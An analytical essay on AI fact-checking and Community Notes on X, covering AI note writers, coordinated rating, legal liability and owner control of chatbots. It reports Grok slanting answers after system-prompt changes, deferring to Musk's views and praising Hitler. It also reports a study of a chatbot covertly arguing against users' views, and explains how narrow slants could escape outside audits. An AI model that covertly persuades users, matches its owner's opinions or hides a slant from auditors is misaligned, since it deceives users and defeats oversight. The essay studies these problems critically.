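NewsGuard looked at posts about the US midterms in October 2026 and found that 93.1% of those making false claims had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a total of about 188. NewsGuard selected posts it had identified as advancing false election claims, including claims of fraud, so the figure can't be applied to all false posts on X. But the 6.9% that had a note is close to the 7.0% that Wack and Warren found among posts Grok judged false.

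In 2024, before AI writers existed, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading posts about that year's election, or 74%, according to Fortune (2024). Together, the two groups' figures suggest that AI writers haven't solved the problem, but they don't show that coverage became worse, because the groups chose different posts.

### One researcher's election bot

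Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, describes an AI note writer in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The bot looks for note requests about US elections, finds evidence and drafts corrections. Several models check each other's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

Finding the evidence was harder than she expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials often explain an incident on Facebook or X, where a person can read the explanation but the bot may not be able to retrieve it. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the explanation, and loses much of its speed advantage.

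Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim doesn't exist yet. If a video seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots, somebody has to find out what happened, and election officials have little time for that on election day. DiResta also notes that rumours sometimes turn out to be true, so an AI can't assume that a familiar-sounding one is false.

The other obstacle was getting raters to approve the notes. During the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026, a rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. It came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the site was updating its totals. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations of fraud. Yet DiResta reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that about fifty Community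 Notes, some written by people and some by AI, failed to win approval.

This is a serious problem for the argument that opponents can agree on concrete facts. Few facts are more concrete than a vote count, but accepting the correction meant giving up evidence that an election was rigged. Better drafting might help a little. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were published, compared with 5.7% of human notes, but that means more than five in six AI notes still went unpublished. If fifty notes on one post all failed to win approval, another note written by an AI would probably fail too.

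### Coordinated rating

Raters can also block or promote notes on purpose. In simulations Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated raters could also push some weak notes over the publication threshold. X has deployed countermeasures.

These studies tested what coordinated raters could do, so they don't establish how often raters coordinate. Ordinary partisanship can have a similar effect without coordination, because contributors disproportionately rate posts they disagree with. In the Los Angeles case, a correction would have stayed hidden if enough people had refused to accept it.

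### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing notes that have good ratings but too few of them. The rule compares each new note with notes that X has already published, using eight measures of their ratings: the strength of support and of opposition from each side, the number of raters on each side, and the number on each side with strong viewpoints.

To be published under the rule, a note must do at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures, and there must be no previously rejected note that did as well as it on all eight. It also needs roughly as much support as eight typical ratings provide, and it must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

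Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. He judged quality using ratings from people X had shown notes to at random, because people who choose which notes to rate often have a stake in the subject.

| Which system would publish the note | Notes | Share of random ratings that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Only X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
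| Only the new rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |

Using the new rule alongside X's system would increase the number of published notes by 39%, and the added notes would be about as good as those that only X publishes. But X's main model had firmly rejected 12,898 of the added notes. According to R Street, it uses that status for notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. Without those notes, the increase would be 25%.

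About a third of the additions would also fail the rule once later ratings came in. If X kept checking them until their status locked, as it does with its own notes, 22,351 would remain. These scored 91.0% with random raters. That version looks well worth trying, though a replay can't show how people would have rated a note after it became public.

The new rule makes notes harder to suppress but easier for coordinated accounts to publish. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current system but only 5.6% under the new rule. However, five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published under the new rule, up from 4.0%. This is worrying because AI can produce plausible false notes in bulk, and publishing a false note that misleads readers with the apparent approval of both sides is worse than hiding a true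 one, which leaves them no better informed than before.

The rule wouldn't have done much for Los Angeles either, because it still requires support from both sides and limited opposition. It helps notes that people have overlooked, but not notes they disagree about.

### Do raters check whether a note is true?

These comparisons of AI and human notes measure success by raters' approval, which is a good measure of quality only if raters notice mistakes. None had fact-checkers test a sample of published AI notes for accuracy.

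Human raters sometimes stop false AI notes. They never approved one that wrongly dated a current clip of a Boston protest to 2017. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the note came from one of the programme's most productive contributors, so a good record evidently didn't earn it automatic approval. But this one case can't show how many false notes raters approve.

The reasons raters tick are more informative. Li and Bakker compared the reasons raters gave for liking or disliking AI and human notes on the same posts.

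| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources (favourable ratings) | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language (favourable ratings) | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased (critical ratings) | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect (critical ratings) | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Not needed (critical ratings) | 36.6% | 25.7% |

AI notes did better than human notes on sources and tone, but critics were about equally likely to call either kind incorrect. Since AI notes had fewer critics, people probably called them incorrect less often overall. These figures could mean that AI notes are at least as accurate as human ones and better written, or that they contain mistakes that good sources and a neutral tone make harder to spot.

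AI notes cited somewhat better sources than human notes did. They cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often, while people were more likely to cite posts on X. About 2.6% of human notes cited Grok, so a note by a person can also rely on an AI's verdict. Even a reliable source may not support the sentence that cites it, and a rater has to open the link to find out.

The revisions to Collaborative Notes suggest that presentation matters a lot to raters. De and colleagues studied 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion. Adopting a suggestion that challenged a factual claim was associated with a rise of 0.085 in the note's score, compared with 0.081 for a formatting suggestion. Criticism of sources had no clear effect, and including a link or anything else that others could check made no significant difference. The sample is small, and raters may have been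 responding to other changes in the same revision. Still, if raters were mainly checking facts, factual corrections should matter much more than formatting.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which tested 15 AI models on health notes, also reports a major weakness in how people currently judge helpfulness. Its alternative first assesses whether the evidence is relevant, then whether the note presents it correctly, and only then whether the note is helpful. A well-written note that misrepresents its source should fail at the second step, before its style can influence the judgment of helpfulness.

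X asks raters whether a note is helpful, and asks about accuracy and sources only as reasons for that answer. It could instead ask some raters only whether the cited page supports the note, before they see anyone else's rating. Researchers could also show raters two notes on the hospital clip, one naming Kuwait and the other Dubai, with the same tone and equally respectable links. If people from both sides approved the two notes equally often, their agreement would be evidence that a note is fair and well written but not that it is true, so platforms would need to check truth separately.

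## Who controls the verdict and who answers for it

An AI that judges every post correctly today could start giving slanted verdicts tomorrow if its owner changed its instructions. This objection is about one company having the power to tell millions of people what is true, so better accuracy doesn't answer it.

Both sides of American politics worry that the people building AI will push their politics into its answers. Vice President JD Vance warned of this on 1 December 2026. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance all but exempted Elon Musk, the one owner with a record of doing it.

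### Who writes the notes on X

Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misleading posts out of the company's hands. But according to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator thought power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

Much of it was passing to X. In the autumn, Miller and colleagues disclosed that in June X's Community Writer, which operates several accounts, had written 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes, and that its notes had drawn 55% of all views of Helpful notes. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *Briefing* that by September X's six accounts were writing more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes.

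X replies that users, "not the platform or an AI", control which notes appear, and that anyone can inspect the code and data. DiResta and Mantzarlis concede that the raters still filter the notes.

However, raters see only some of the notes that X's software drafts. In June, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which some 3,600 reached Helpful status. People can still write the missing notes themselves, so X has great influence over the supply of notes but not a monopoly.

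Outside developers could in principle balance that influence. Of 65 AI accounts that began X's admission test, 32 went on to submit notes to raters, and 19 were still active in June, including X's own. The same rules apply to everyone, but outsiders have to pay to use Grok or search X's posts, which notes often cite, while X's engineers do both for free. X also bars developers from using its content to train a foundation or frontier model, although its own CN Grok learned from Community Notes data.

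Anyone could see from the open data in May that a few accounts dominated, but outsiders learned that X ran most of them only when X said so. The published code now lists the accounts. X could also disclose, on the rating form and beside published notes, when its own AI wrote a note.

Musk has taken sides on some of the claims that notes address. DiResta writes that he amplified false allegations of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, and that no note on them won approval. She blames the consensus rule, not interference by X. But the rule also makes it hard for an owner to order a note published, a protection that is missing when a verdict takes effect without raters.

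### How instructions have changed Grok's answers

The easiest way to change a chatbot's answers is through its *system prompt*, the instructions that a company gives it before every conversation. Most documented cases involve Grok, which Musk's company xAI developed.

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). This is the case closest to fact-checking, because the change affected Grok's answers about who spreads false claims.

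In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. The change had bypassed the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add further checks and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

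Other changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under successive versions of the prompt. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the newspaper's findings as quoted by FlowingData (2025).

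When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt. Under a July prompt with the instruction to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the 41 questions. This is strong evidence that the instructions affected the answers, because the newspaper recreated the older prompts and asked the same questions under each. An outside expert, Lucas Hansen, also traced Grok's July shift to a new prompt, Fortune (2025) reports.

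The same test suggests that Musk's control was imprecise, since many answers moved the opposite way. Blunt instructions can also backfire. After xAI instructed Grok to be politically incorrect, the chatbot publicly praised Hitler, and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

An owner's opinions can affect a model's answers even if nobody instructs the model to follow them. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when asked what it "thought", the model inferred that it should match the views of the company or Musk. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI revised the prompt to instruct Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis".

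A slant can also come from the sources a model finds. In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked two models three times whom to vote for in each of 479 American races, using the companies' developer interfaces. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when GPT-6.1 Sol picked a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question.

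In another version, when the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Its preference may have depended largely on what it found online, although the question had changed too. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some Grok queries. None of this establishes that anyone told either model to favour a party. Recommending a candidate is also different from checking a fact, but a model that relies on partisan sources when recommending candidates could do the same when checking facts.

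Other companies may also interfere with their chatbots' answers, but changes to Grok are unusually easy to spot because it replies in public, where thousands of people can compare its answers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how people began to question whether Musk or his staff were meddling with Grok's answers soon after its launch, and how X users later started asking it to settle their arguments anyway.

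### How much a covert slant could achieve

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what an owner might gain from a hidden instruction. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters who had already used it for four weeks continued using it for another eight. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

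| | Covert arguments for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full attitude scale, and not at all on the monthly income question.

One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more chances. But rarity explains only part of the result. A brief aside in a chat about something else is probably also a weak way to persuade people. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments shifted the people they reached by 0.068 standard deviations,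 less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An owner who made the chatbot more biased would persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

Slanted fact-checks may still do harm. Someone who asks Grok whether a post is true has already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. In another experiment on the same platform, which is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced view and others a favourable one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

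*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A one-line label has little room for information, which limits that advantage. But readers in experiments on AI fact-checks changed their ratings of a headline after a wrong verdict, so a slanted label could still affect how people judge a headline even if it persuades nobody on a wider political question.

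Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a covert campaign on abortion would probably achieve less. But the researchers used only a restrained system prompt, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources.

Velez and colleagues point out that a slant has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers. This works well for a broad shift like the one the New York Times measured, but less well for a narrow one. If an auditor resubmitted 1,000 posts every week and five were about a particular senator, the owner could reverse the verdict on all five and move the overall share of "false" verdicts by at most half a percentage point. That change is easy to miss when Grok gives contradictory verdicts on at least 5% of the posts it judges repeatedly. To detect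 it, an auditor would need many posts about the same senator, and would have to think of checking that senator.

### The case against central verdicts from anyone

Some critics would object to a central verdict even from an honest owner, and they object to human fact-checkers for the same reason. Meta took this position in January 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in a company announcement that experts have their own biases, which had affected what some fact-checkers chose to check and how. He argued that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a tool for censorship.

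Kaplan also said that in December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that the company thought one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

But this estimate covers removals under all of Meta's content rules, many of them by automated systems. It doesn't measure how often fact-checkers were wrong. If anything, it is a better argument against automated enforcement than against human fact-checking. Meta responded by requiring more certainty before its systems removed a post, and by using large language models as a second check in some cases.

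In an open letter, the International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits fact-checking organisations, rejected the charge of censorship. Its members could not remove anything from Facebook or Instagram, and Meta decided what happened to a post after they rated it. Meta also exempted politicians' own statements from the programme.

The fact-checkers are right about removals, but their ratings could also reduce the number of people who saw a post. Facebook showed the hospital clip to fewer people after AFP rated it false. Someone who lost readers after a disputed rating had a real grievance, but a platform could address this by letting fact-checks add an explanation without reducing a post's reach.

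Meta also kept central control after it dropped fact-checkers. It ended the American programme for every user with a single announcement, and it still writes the rules for which notes appear. People who object to one body deciding what is true should object equally to one company deciding which corrections users see.

### When a false label is against the law

In the United States, a person who thinks a fact-check is wrong has little chance in court. The journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the fact-checkers at Science Feedback over labels on two of his videos about climate change, one reading "missing context" and the other "partly false". He said the first label linked to a page refuting a claim he had never made. In October 2022, a federal court in California dismissed the case. It treated the labels as opinions protected by the First Amendment and reasoned that calling an assessment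 a fact-check doesn't make it a provable statement of fact.

Stossel's complaint describes an error that software could easily make when it matches new posts to old fact-checks. But the ruling may not protect every AI verdict. Whether context is missing is a matter of judgement, but a court could test a claim such as "this video was not filmed in London". American law also tends to give an opinion more protection when readers can see the facts behind it, so platforms have a legal reason to show sources. A wrong label is defamatory only if it damages someone's reputation, for example by implying that the post's author lied.

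Suppose an AI falsely writes that the man in the hospital clip has a criminal record. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from most legal claims over what other people post, but that protection is hard to apply when the platform's own model wrote the sentence. It may also apply less clearly to Community Notes than it used to, because X's software now writes about half of the notes that appear, although human raters approve each one.

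Even without the shield, a claimant has to prove defamation. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The court found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage.

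A platform that labelled posts for everyone would find it harder to use this reasoning, because it would be asking readers to trust its labels while arguing in court that no reasonable reader would. Many more people would also see each label, which would make damage easier to show.

### Duties in Europe and limits on governments in India

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates platforms' overall systems more than individual verdicts. At least once a year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and free expression. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. These duties cover both misleading posts and mistaken moderation.

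The law also gives users a right of appeal. A platform that removes a post or reduces its visibility for breaking the law or the platform's own rules must tell the author why. The author then has six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it entirely to software. An author who loses can go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

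The appeal right covers only restrictions on a post. If an AI labels an accurate post "false" but doesn't reduce its reach, the platform could argue that it has restricted nothing, even though readers may trust the post less.

Governments could issue verdicts, but then they would often be judging claims about their own conduct. In 2023, India amended its internet rules so that a government unit could identify online information about the central government's business as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up risked losing its legal protection for what users write. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the rule. Two Bombay High Court judges split on the case in January 2024, and that September a third sided with the challengers, finding that the rule was too vague and violated the rights to free speech and equality.

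The ruling was about a government forcing platforms to act, so it doesn't stop officials from publishing evidence. During the 2020 American election, the cybersecurity agency CISA ran a page called Rumor Control that explained common rumours. DiResta considers the page highly useful, and says it is why Donald Trump fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs, and later had him investigated. Official evidence can therefore also depend on the goodwill of whoever is in power.

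### What the author of a wrongly flagged post can do

If a platform labels the Kuwaiti newspaper's accurate post of the hospital clip "false", the newspaper's options depend on who issued the label.

A newspaper that disputes a Community Note on its post can ask X to have more contributors review the note, and contributors can rate it unhelpful or propose a better one. Under Meta's fact-checking programme, the newspaper can dispute the rating with the organisation that issued it. If Grok gives the wrong answer in a reply, the newspaper can post the evidence underneath and ask again, but people who saw the first answer may never see the second. In Europe, the newspaper can use the formal complaint procedure if the platform has also reduced the post's reach.

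Handling appeals would take far more work if an AI issued verdicts on every post. In the earlier example of a million posts, the AI flagged 67,000. If a tenth of the authors appealed and a person spent five minutes on each case, the reviews would take about 560 hours. If the AI cleared 99.5% of accurate posts instead of 95%, the reviews would take about 190 hours.

Speed matters as much as capacity, because a post gets most of its attention early. A newspaper that wins its appeal after three days has already lost most of the readers its post would have reached. A platform could suspend the label as soon as an author supplies plausible new evidence, but people who post false claims would abuse this if it were automatic. It would be safer to replace the verdict with the evidence from both sides until a person decides the appeal. If the newspaper wins, the platform should restore the post's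 reach and send a correction to everyone who saw the label.
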